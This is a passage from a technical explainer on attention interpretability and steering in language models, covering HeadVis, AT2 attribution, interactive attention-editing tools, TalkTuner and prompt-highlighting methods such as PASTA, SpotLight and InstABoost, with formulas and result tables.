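where *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so the largest terms show what the head matched. A similar sum for the value and output matrices shows what it copied.

In one poem, a head used rhyme to predict where a line should end. It attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", a strong link that looks meaningless on a heat map. HeadVis showed that the head had matched a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, which made the model more likely to end the line after "gleam".

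A single head can also do several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that an earlier study had described as measuring the width of a line, by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, it also linked the two halves of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". The queries, keys and outputs for the three jobs fell into separate clusters. When the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, they found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not been able to see from the attention patterns or the features.

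By contrast, a head known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions had no such questions among its strongest examples in ordinary text, and the features it matched differed from one example to the next. In each example, though, it seemed to find and copy content that the model had marked as relevant. The researchers' best guess is that this is one general job, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test that guess.

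They tested a head that mostly attends between places and people. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list. To check this pattern, they generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and said all of them were in one country, when one was not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. It does this because its matrices reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. Before the head processes them, their vectors point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Afterward, the similarity between the country's query and its cities' keys is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere.

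In ordinary text, the head was much harder to understand. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. HeadVis showed that the vector at "a" contained features for Zambia. An earlier head had added them by attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned before. The later head was responding to a mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia rather than to the word "a" itself. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With the names of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

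This case shows that the labels on a heat map can mislead even when the weight is high and the head is doing something meaningful. Rollout could in principle trace "a" back to "chikumbuso", but it averages over heads, which might hide the link.

HeadVis requires access to a model's internal numbers, a large dictionary of features (10 million in this case) and much skilled work. Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand the head in the Zambia example, and many of the head's other examples don't fit the pattern they found. They studied one link at a time, so they would miss a rule like "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B". The public version of the tool also doesn't let users type in new sentences or rank all heads by their attention on a chosen link, both of which they did here.

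### Learning which heads to rely on

Understanding thousands of heads this way would take too long for someone who only wants to know which passage of a document a chatbot used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a quicker method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), to learn from deletions how much to rely on each head.

For each passage *s* in the prompt, AT2 adds up the attention mass that the passage receives from each head, averages it over the tokens of the reply, and multiplies it by a coefficient for that head:

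$$\text{score}_\theta(s)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s)$$

Here *a<sub>lh</sub>*(*s*) is the averaged attention mass from head *h* in layer *l*, and θ<sub>lh</sub> is that head's coefficient. The smallest Llama 3.1 has 1,024 heads, so it needs 1,024 coefficients. An invented example with two heads shows what difference the coefficients make.

| | Coefficient | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
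|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Plain average | | 0.200 | 0.325 |
| AT2 score | | 0.275 | 0.075 |

The plain average ranks passage 2 first because head B attends to it so strongly. If head B's attention has predicted little in deletion tests, head B gets a small coefficient and passage 1 ranks first.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues let a model answer a prompt, hid a random half of the prompt's tokens on average, and recorded how probable the original answer still was. AT2's prediction for this probability is the sum of the scores of the tokens that remain. Training looks for the coefficients that make predictions and results agree best:

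$$\max_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_{v}\Big(\operatorname{logit}p_i(v),\ \sum_{s\in v}\text{score}_\theta(s)\Big)$$

In this formula, *v* is the set of tokens left in prompt *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) is the probability of the original answer, and the logit converts probabilities to log odds, which are better suited to a sum of scores. With 2,000 prompts and 32 random deletions for each, training takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but it is needed only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as one run of the model, even if fused attention has discarded the weights and the program has to recompute them. Methods that delete parts of every new prompt need at least 32 runs to do as well.

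Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and on answers to questions about documents, using Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also applied it to a small DeepSeek model to see which parts of the model's written reasoning had influenced its final answer. In one test, they deleted the five highest-scoring passages or tokens and measured how much less probable the answer became. In another, they made random deletions and checked whether the scores correctly ranked their effects. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for each prompt. Coefficients from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those from the task itself.

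On questions that require information from two of several passages, the models gave better answers on a second try with only the passages that had the highest AT2 scores.

These results partly restore the value of attention as evidence. In the 2019 dispute, the classifiers' attention weights matched the effects of deletions poorly, but AT2 passes a similar test on unseen prompts using only attention weights and one fixed number per head. A person looking at a heat map doesn't have those numbers, though.

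A fixed number per head is also a crude correction. It can adjust for a head whose value vectors are usually short, but not for differences in vector length between the tokens a head attends to. It can't distinguish between the three functions of a head like the one that handles years, split words and line breaks. Because AT2 adds up separate scores, it can't represent two passages that state the same fact, where the answer changes only if both are deleted.

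Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another limit, which applies to any method based on attention. A model attends to whatever helps it compute the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one it writes. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it has probably attended to passages that support each. When it writes "cat", the scores may still highlight a passage about dogs.

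## What happens when a person edits attention by hand?

Better measures of attention still don't show for certain whether a particular weight matters to the output. People can test this by changing the weight and having the model recompute the output with everything else held fixed. Developers built early tools for this in 2017 and 2018, when many translation models were still recurrent networks. These networks computed one row of attention weights over the source sentence for each word they generated.

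### Dragging a weight

*Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017) presented a tool from the Korean internet company Naver. An attention-based translation network normally computes the weights itself and predicts the next word from the blended source vectors and its own running state. Lee and colleagues changed the program to accept weights from the user instead. The user picks a point in the translation and sees a bar with a circle for each source word. Dragging a circle changes that word's weight, and the tool shows the new probabilities for the next word.

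An example is the sentence "As a bass player, he is known for his highly distinctive tone and phrasing." Korean has separate words for tone of voice and the timbre of an instrument, and "tone" here means timbre. The network favored the word for tone of voice when the weights on "highly" and "tone" were high, but favored the word for timbre when the weight on "distinctive" was high.

"Distinctive" helps more than "tone", probably because the recurrent network had already mixed information about the bass player into the vector at "distinctive". The slider labeled "distinctive" therefore controls that information as well as the word itself.

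To see how such an edit works, suppose there are only two candidate translations and three source words, and each source word's vector adds a fixed positive or negative amount to the log odds of "timbre". The network multiplies each amount by the word's attention weight and adds the results.

| | Push towards "timbre" | Model's weights | After dragging | Search for "timbre" | Search for "tone of voice" |
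|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highly | −2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| distinctive | +3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| tone | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "timbre" | | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

With the model's own weights, the log odds are −0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is a probability of 0.38. The user then drags the weight on "distinctive" from 0.20 to 0.60. The other two weights shrink so that all three still sum to 1, and the probability rises to 0.78.

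### Searching for the weights that favour a word

The last two columns of the table illustrate the tool's automatic mode. The user chooses an output word *y*, and the program searches for the weights *w* that make it most likely:

$$\max_w\ \log p(y\mid w)\quad\text{with}\quad w_i\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_i w_i=1$$

The program adjusts the scores before the softmax rather than the weights, so the weights stay positive and add up to 1. It starts each score at the logarithm of the model's weight, which reproduces the original weights exactly. It then changes the scores in small steps that raise the probability of *y*. It can do this for one word or for a whole translation.

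Lee and colleagues wanted weights that were easier to read. The network computes its weights before the next word is chosen, so they resemble a mixture of the alignments for several possible translations. For example, a Korean translation of the example sentence could start with either "bass" or "he", and before the first word the network gave "bass" a weight of 0.14 and "he" a weight of 0.07. Once the word is known, the search can look for weights that suit that word alone. In their example, the new weights looked much more like a word alignment.

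However, the search finds the attention weights that would make a given word as likely as possible, not the weights the network used to produce the translation. It can find such weights for a wrong word as well as for a right one. In the table, it puts all the weight on "distinctive" for "timbre" and all of it on "highly" for "tone of voice", and either result would look like a clear explanation on a heat map.

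The result can also depend on where the search starts. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, ran a similar search on a transformer without requiring the weights to add up to 1. They first added a single-head attention layer and trained it to predict each translated word from the source sentence alone. They then combined the alignments from both translation directions and compared them with human alignments for German and English.

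| Method | Alignment error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Average of all the transformer's heads | 50.9 |
| Extra layer | 27.1 |
| Extra layer, then search | 21.2 |
| Search from random weights | 61.3 |
| Giza++, a standard alignment program | 21.4 |

Starting from the extra layer's weights, three small steps were enough to match the standard program. Starting from random weights, the same procedure gave meaningless alignments, which differed from one random start to another. The search is therefore good at refining an alignment that is already roughly right, which is useful for tasks such as copying formatting from a document to its translation. But raising a word's probability doesn't by itself produce a sensible alignment.

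### Clicking to redirect or remove attention

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) built on the Naver prototype with *Seq2Seq-Vis*, a tool to help developers find out why a translation went wrong. Users select an output word and click on the source words that should get more attention, clicking repeatedly to add more weight. The tool overwrites the model's attention weights for that output word and shows the new result beside the old one. The researchers demonstrated this on a small model that converts dates to a standard format. The model had split its attention between two characters when writing the last digits of the year.

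Their main case shows why it is worth looking at the attention before editing it. A German sentence meant "The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets", but the model's translation ended "when it gets to the streets". The model's attention to "dunkel", the German word for "dark", was already very high after "gets", where "dark" belonged, so increasing it would not have addressed the cause of the error. The model had given "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark", and the procedure that compares alternative translations had dropped "dark" too early. When the user clicked on "dark" in the list of candidates, the model produced the correct translation.

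In other cases, the attention does seem to be at fault. In *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea", it wrongly concluded that "A woman is drinking green tea" must be true. The attention table linked the two occurrences of "green", although one describes a jacket and the other tea. When the user removed this link, the answer changed to "neutral", meaning the second sentence may or may not be true.

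This is good evidence that the link contributed to the mistake. The edit isn't a general repair, because the user already knew the right answer and the model would make the same mistake on the next such pair. Liu and colleagues also let five PhD-level students with a background in language processing use the tool for 30 minutes. Most said it helped them find possible problems with the model, but some thought it offered too little guidance for people who didn't know the model well.

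### From one row of weights to thousands

A user of the Naver tool has to consider about 14 weights to change one word in the translation of the bass-player sentence. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, so after a 500-token prompt it computes about 8 million weights for each token it writes, which is too many for anyone to set by hand.

Edits also have less predictable effects in a transformer than in the recurrent translators. In those translators, the blend of source vectors goes almost directly into the prediction of the next word. In a transformer, the edited head is only one of many that add to the residual stream, and later layers process the result further. Other heads may still supply the information that the user tried to remove. Maka and colleagues suspected this of the heads that link pronouns to nouns. Earlier layers may also have copied that information into the vectors of other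 tokens.

Developers have therefore looked for larger units to edit. *T3-Vis* (2021) describes a tool that lets users remove whole heads from a transformer and examine the effect. Other tools make the same change in many heads at once, usually when the user highlights part of the prompt, but someone still has to decide which heads to include. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) describes a procedure that steers each head separately and tests the model's performance. For the smallest Llama 3.1, this requires 1,024 tests per dataset before anyone can use the control. The best results came from steering heads that did well on several datasets.

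A more radical option is to design the model for editing. *Attention Manifolds* (2026) presents a language model with learned two-dimensional attention surfaces that people can edit directly, with each change visible on the surface. In one experiment, such edits suppressed specific content. The paper warns that people could use the same method to censor legitimate output.

### Do people do better when they can edit attention?

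None of the three early tools came with a controlled trial, and there seems to be no published trial that measured how well people do when they edit the attention of a text-generating model. In the closest trials with text, people edited the words instead. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora (2022) reports a study in which participants changed a text to make a classifier less confident. During their training, some of them saw highlights on the words that mattered most. For a BERT-based classifier, the usual kinds of highlights did not help them do better afterwards, but people did learn to manipulate BERT when the highlights came from a much simpler model that imitated it. Tools for current language models also tend not to change attention weights. The one in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) highlights the parts of a prompt that influenced an answer, and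 the user then rewrites the prompt and runs the model again.

The closest trial of attention editing used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. *PromptCharm* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave users a slider for any word in the prompt. The slider multiplies the word's attention output by a number between 0.5 and 2 in every layer that connects the text with the image, so users don't have to choose among heads. In one example, the prompt asked for a wolf sitting next to a human child, and the model drew several wolves and no child. With "wolf" turned down to 0.5, it drew one wolf and one child.

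Twelve people then tried to recreate three target images, each with a different tool. The table gives the average similarity to the target, where 1 means identical.

| Tool | Simplest image | All three images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt editor | 0.521 | 0.479 |
| Editor with automatic rewriting of prompts | 0.707 | 0.574 |
| PromptCharm | 0.708 | 0.648 |

PromptCharm had a clear advantage on the two harder images, which contained several subjects. Participants adjusted attention 4.3 times on average and rated this feature highest, with a median of 6.5 out of 7. But PromptCharm also included automatic rewriting, a browser for artistic styles, a display of the attention weights and a way to repaint parts of the image. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that lacked only the attention sliders, so they could not measure how much the sliders contributed.

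Two other trials tested whether editing attention helps people judge an AI's answers. Both used models that analyse images, so their results may not apply to text, where a person can't see at a glance which part of the input should matter.

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) recruited 90 people in six groups of 15. The model answered questions about photographs, such as "What is the man doing?", and participants predicted whether it would answer correctly. One group saw no explanations, and another saw the model's attention as a map over the photograph. A third group also saw this map and made a prediction, then drew a new map. The model multiplied its image features by the drawing and answered again. Participants tried to correct the first answer if it had been wrong and to change it if it had been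 right.

The people who drew maps were more confident in their first predictions than the other groups that saw explanations, but their average accuracy, which is reported only in charts, was lower. Alipour and colleagues interpret the added confidence as trust and as evidence of a better understanding of the model, but it looks more like overconfidence, since accuracy did not rise with it. Drawing also took time, so people who drew maps had less practice. They completed about 68 trials each in sessions limited to an hour, compared with 122 for people who only looked at maps. Alipour and colleagues suggest that the drawings may have helped little because they changed only how the model used the photograph, not how it used the question. They also think several rounds of drawing per photograph might work better than one.

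Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always …*, tested CHM-Corr++, a tool for guiding a bird classifier. The classifier finds the 50 training photographs most similar to a new one, divides the new photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and compares these with patches from the 50 candidates. Users could choose which patches it compared. Nguyen and colleagues call this controlling the model's attention, although it involves no softmax weights. In one case, the classifier used only patches of a bird's body and identified the bird as a summer tanager. When a user added the beak, the classifier correctly changed its answer to cardinal.

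Eighteen people with expertise in machine learning, most of them students, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer. Half the original answers were correct, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of decisions that were right.

| Classifier's original answer | Explanation only | Explanation and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.21 | 86.79 |
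| Wrong | 60.13 | 59.39 |
| All | 72.68 | 73.57 |

The overall difference of 0.9 points was not statistically significant. Accuracy varied by more than 10 points between participants, so the trial could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

The results within the editing group suggest why editing helped so little. Participants changed the patches about twice per photograph, and they seem to have trusted an answer more if it stayed the same. When the classifier's original answer was correct, they were right 90.80 percent of the time if it stayed the same and 75.21 percent if it changed. When the original answer was wrong, they were right 52.55 percent of the time if it stayed the same and 65.43 percent if their edits led the classifier to the correct species. Editing therefore helped people reject a mistake mainly when it changed the classifier's answer. No choice of patches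 could produce the right answer if none of the 50 candidate photographs showed the right species. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that most of the birds were large and centred, so the classifier's attention was usually in the right place before any edits.

### Editing the model's picture of the user

A person may be able to use four labelled controls even if they can't do much with 8 million weights. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, which shows what a chatbot appears to have inferred about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can correct each inference and have the chatbot answer again. The chatbot was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

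TalkTuner edits the residual stream instead of the attention weights. Chen and colleagues generated thousands of conversations with invented users and trained simple classifiers on the chatbot's internal vectors to recognise user attributes, such as a college education. To change how the chatbot represents the user, the program adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in ten of the layers. For each attribute, they tested 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Another model, GPT-4, compared pairs of answers written under opposite settings and matched them to the right settings in 93 to 100 percent of cases.

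The vectors that were best for reading an attribute were not the best for changing it. For gender, one set of classifiers read the attribute correctly 94 percent of the time, but adding its vectors changed the answers as intended for only 80 percent of the questions. A second set read gender correctly 91 percent of the time, and adding its vectors worked for 93 percent of the questions. TalkTuner therefore uses the first set for the display and the second for the controls, so the user doesn't directly change the number on the screen.

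In a study with 19 participants, the display was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time after six turns of conversation. Averaged over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent). When the display was wrong about a user, it could still show how the chatbot had classified them. One man saw that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, and it was suggesting dresses.

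Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were none after they set the user's socioeconomic status to low. People could discover these biases without knowing about heads or layers, because they understood what each control meant. However, the study tested only one model, and most participants were students or researchers. It also didn't measure whether they made better decisions.

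TalkTuner's developers chose the four attributes in advance. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that creates controls for each prompt. It generates several drafts, identifies the main directions in which their internal vectors differ, and gives the user a labelled slider for each direction.

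## How does a highlighted passage change attention while the model runs?

Highlighting is another control that people can use without knowing about heads or layers. The user marks part of a prompt, such as "Do not use any commas", and a program raises the attention weights on those tokens in many heads for every token the model writes. PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost all do this, but they differ in how much they raise the weights and in which heads.

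### Multiplying weights and adding to scores

Suppose a head gives the highlighted span an attention mass of *p*, and a program multiplies every weight in the span by *m*. The weights no longer add up to 1, so the program divides all of them by their new total, *mp* + 1 − *p*. The span's new mass is

$$p'=\frac{mp}{mp+1-p}$$

Adding a constant to the span's scores before the softmax does the same thing. In the softmax,

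$$e^{s+c}=e^{c}\,e^{s}$$

so adding *c* to a score multiplies that token's count by *e<sup>c</sup>* before the softmax divides by the total. Adding the natural logarithm of *m* to every score in the span is therefore the same as multiplying the span's weights by *m* and rescaling. Dividing all the weights outside the span by *m* and rescaling also gives this result. In each case, the tokens in the span keep their weights relative to one another, and so do the tokens outside it.

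In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced PASTA, which multiplies every attention weight outside the highlighted span by 0.01. They write that they preferred multiplication to addition because adding a large constant would make the highlighted tokens almost equal. This is true of adding to the weights after the softmax, but adding to the scores before the softmax preserves the ratios between the highlighted tokens' weights. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.08 and 0.02, adding 1 to each weight gives 1.08 and 1.02, which almost eliminates the first token's fourfold lead.

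*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) presents SpotLight, which chooses a multiplier for each head to bring the total attention on the highlighted span close to a target. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) presents InstABoost, which adds one constant to the span's attention scores in every head.

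The table shows how the three methods change the attention of an invented head that attends mostly to a sink, the marker at the start of the prompt. The highlighted span is the instruction, which starts with an attention mass of 0.10.

| | Span's weights multiplied by | Added to its scores | Opening marker | Instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
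| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| InstABoost, multiplier 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| PASTA, factor 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

With PASTA, the question's share falls from 0.10 to less than 0.01, so this head passes on almost nothing about the question. The calculation covers only one head processing one token. If a program steers several layers, each one passes altered vectors to the next, which then computes different queries and keys, so this calculation can't give the combined effect.

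### PASTA and the choice of heads

In a head that PASTA steers, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* becomes

$$A'_{ij}=\begin{cases}A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \text{ is in the span}\\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where α is 0.01 and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the total that makes the row add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues advise against setting α to 0, because the steered heads would then lose the rest of the prompt completely.

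They steer only selected heads. To choose them, they steer each head on its own and measure the model's performance on 1,000 examples of a task. LLaMA-7B, the 2023 Meta model they mainly used, has 1,024 heads, so each task requires over a million tests. They did this for four tasks and kept the heads that ranked near the top on all four. Fifty-three heads ranked in the top 400 on every task. If the four rankings had been unrelated, only about 24 heads would have done so, which suggests that some heads are useful for highlighting in general.

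The first task gave the model a short biography and asked for the person's occupation in JSON, a format that other programs can read. The second asked it to rewrite a biography with "they" instead of "she" and "he". The researchers highlighted the instruction in both tasks. The third asked the model to name a person's occupation from a biography, and the researchers highlighted the first sentence, which states the occupation. The fourth gave the model an old fact and a new one, such as that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but now plays baseball, and the researchers highlighted the new one. The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B in percent. The average counts each task equally and includes two measures that the table omits.

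| | Valid JSON | Right occupation in JSON | All pronouns changed | Occupation named | New fact preferred | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 60.0 | 54.9 | 66.3 | 87.4 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| Prompt with three worked examples | 84.9 | 73.6 | 55.3 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 73.5 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other three tasks | 88.2 | 49.1 | 81.3 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 85.9 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks | 96.6 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 95.5 |

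These results are now mainly of historical interest. LLaMA-7B was not trained to follow instructions. Vicuna, a version that was, changed all the pronouns 94.7 percent of the time without steering, so PASTA could add little on that task. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that among newer models, PASTA helped Qwen3-4B but made Gemma 3 12B much worse at changing pronouns. It also reports that PASTA almost tripled the running time.

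When someone highlights a new kind of instruction, nobody will have chosen heads for it, so the third row is a better guide than the fourth. In that row, the share of replies that were valid JSON rose by 28 points, but the share with the right occupation fell by 6. GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, did much worse. With heads chosen on all four tasks, 91.5 percent of its replies were valid JSON, but only 18.6 percent gave the right occupation. With heads chosen for the JSON task alone, 85.7 percent were valid JSON and 79.4 percent gave the right occupation. The highlight was the same each time, so the choice of heads caused the difference.

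Steering all the attention heads made LLaMA-7B worse at the JSON task than not steering it. Zhang and colleagues think this amplifies the highlighted text at the expense of other information the model needs. Steering more heads made the model follow the instruction more closely up to a point, after which its answers got worse. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

### SpotLight and its target

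Venkateswaran and Contractor steer every head in every layer, but only where the span has too little attention. For each token it processes, a head first computes its weights as usual, and SpotLight adds up the mass ψ on the span. If ψ is below the target τ, it adds

$$b=\ln\frac{\tau}{\psi}$$

to each of the span's scores, and the head computes the softmax again. If ψ is already at or above the target, SpotLight does nothing.

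The constant multiplies the span's weights by τ/ψ, so their sum would be exactly τ if the softmax didn't then rescale everything. After rescaling, the new mass is

$$\psi'=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau-\psi}$$

With a mass of 0.10 and a target of 0.3, the span's new mass is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. To reach 0.3, SpotLight would have to multiply the span's weights by 3.86 instead of 3. The target τ is a maximum for the heads that SpotLight steers, because Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the new mass lies between τ/(1 + τ) and τ. Guardieiro and colleagues describe SpotLight as enforcing a minimum mass, but they give the same formula for the constant.

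The SpotLight paper compares its method with a version that scales the attention weights directly to match the target. The direct version did worse, especially with high targets, and the paper suggests that it distorts the distribution of attention. But scaling the weights this way is equivalent to adding a larger constant to the highlighted tokens' scores than SpotLight adds, so the direct version may have done worse simply because it shifted attention more. If the highlighted passage starts with 0.10 of the attention and the target is 0.5, SpotLight raises its share to 0.36, while direct scaling raises it to 0.5.

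Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters with a target of 0.1. The IFEval benchmark contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Before running it, they had another model rewrite each prompt to separate the instructions from the task. Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction in 42 percent of the prompts without steering, 44 percent with PASTA and 51 percent with SpotLight. The other six models also did better with SpotLight than with PASTA.

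The gain may be smaller than this suggests. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) rewrote the same prompts in a similar way. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.5 percent without steering and 76.3 percent with their own implementation of SpotLight at a target of 0.1. Their scoring was slightly stricter, which makes the original baseline of 42 percent even harder to explain.

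SpotLight also helped models answer questions from ten paragraphs, only two of which contained the necessary facts. When Venkateswaran and Contractor highlighted those facts, the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered exactly right rose from 54 to 59 percent. But only the steered model was given the location of the facts, so a fairer comparison would have put asterisks around the same sentences in the unsteered model's prompt.

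In Llama 3.1 8B, steering all heads worked better than steering only one head or one layer, and these narrower interventions often did worse than no steering. Zhang and colleagues, however, had found that steering all heads made LLaMA-7B worse. The results probably differ largely because the methods steer with different strength. PASTA raises the highlighted passage's share of a head's attention from 0.10 to 0.92, whereas SpotLight with a target of 0.1 would leave that head unchanged.

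### InstABoost and the theory of competing rules

InstABoost adds the same constant *B* to every score in the span, in all heads and layers. This multiplies the span's weights by *M* = *e<sup>B</sup>* before rescaling. Dangal and Shakya made this kind of change to function words and saw no clear benefit, so the choice of tokens presumably matters.

The differences between the three methods depend on how much attention a head already gives the span. The table shows the span's attention mass after steering, with the same settings as before.

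| Mass before steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

SpotLight has the largest effect on heads that normally put little attention on the instruction. Some of these heads are probably idle, with most of their attention on a sink, and SpotLight would make them pass on information from the instruction. InstABoost hardly changes such heads and mainly amplifies those that already attend to the instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues say this is why InstABoost doesn't need a search for suitable heads.

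They chose a fixed constant because of a theory that treats each layer as a collection of if-then rules competing for attention. Take the prompt "Answer as if you are sad. How do you define art?" The instruction supplies a rule like "if you are answering, sound sad", and the question supplies "if you are answering, say what art is". The theory assumes that the model divides its attention equally among all the rules whose conditions hold and gives almost none to the others. If *m* of these rules come from the instruction and *k* from everything else, the weights after adding *B* are

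$$\text{instruction rule: }\frac{e^{B}}{me^{B}+k}\qquad\text{other rule: }\frac{1}{me^{B}+k}$$

Suppose two instruction rules and eight other items each start with an attention weight of 0.10. Multiplying the weights of the two rules by 5, then rescaling all ten weights to sum to 1, raises each rule to 0.28 and lowers each of the other items to 0.056.

Text that conflicts with the instruction then has to push harder to override it. The required push grows by a factor of

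$$\frac{me^{B}+k}{m+k}$$

which is 18/10 = 1.8 in the example. The protection fades as the reply gets longer, because each step adds to the competing rules. With 98 of them instead of eight, the factor is only 1.08.

The boost also weakens rules the model needs. In the theory, a rule takes effect only if its contribution exceeds a threshold. If *B* is too large, the contribution of "say what art is" falls below that threshold, and the reply is sad but doesn't define art.

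Guardieiro and colleagues proved these results for an idealised model, then tested a small network trained to apply such rules. With a larger *B*, misleading text generally had to appear more times before the network made a mistake. Its accuracy on problems without misleading text fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent as *B* rose to 2.5, a multiplier of about 12. The theory gives a reason to expect a trade-off, but it can't predict the best *B* for a real language model, where instructions are rarely simple if-then rules and tokens don't all start with equal scores.

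They also offer a proof that SpotLight can suppress rules from the question. The proof assumes that the instruction ends up with at least the target attention mass, τ, but under SpotLight's formula, a head that needs steering always stays below the target. The proof could use the lower limit of τ/(1 + τ) instead, but then the target would have to be higher to suppress the rules.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B. In the emotion tasks, the model answered 50 questions for each of six emotions, with an instruction to express that emotion. In the persona tasks, it had to answer as if it were seeking power or wealth. The question-answering tasks covered trivia and common misconceptions, with an instruction to answer correctly. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the instruction.

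| | Emotion | Persona | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 16.0 | 59.0 |
| Instruction without steering | 69.3 | 86.0 | 62.5 |
| PASTA | 82.3 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| SpotLight | 92.7 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 88.0 | 92.5 | 62.5 |

InstABoost improved on the plain instruction for emotions and personas. On question answering, the margins of error are about 7 points either way, so the differences may be due to chance. InstABoost scored the same as the unsteered model on both the trivia and the misconceptions. Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the multiplier *M* between 1 and 20 on separate examples, and may have settled on 1, which means no steering. Tuning could not turn PASTA off in this way, because they kept its factor at 0.01.

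SpotLight scored highest for emotions, but the classifier that judged the replies checked whether each one expressed the right emotion, not whether it answered the question.

### When the model follows the highlight and ignores the question

Guardieiro and colleagues measured this problem by having another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the relevance of each reply. A reply got 0 if it ignored the question, 1 if it only mentioned the topic, and 2 if it attempted an answer, even a wrong one. Gemini also rated fluency separately.

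Llama 3 8B was asked to define art while sounding sad. With SpotLight at a target of 0.2, it produced a sigh and a definition, which scored 2 for relevance. At a target of 0.4, it wrote about its deep sadness and never mentioned art, which scored 0. With InstABoost, it still produced a definition at a multiplier of 19. In a persona task, the model was asked whether to fabricate evidence against a corrupt politician. With SpotLight, it repeated the instruction instead of answering, writing "I seek to stop the politician as if you were seeking power."

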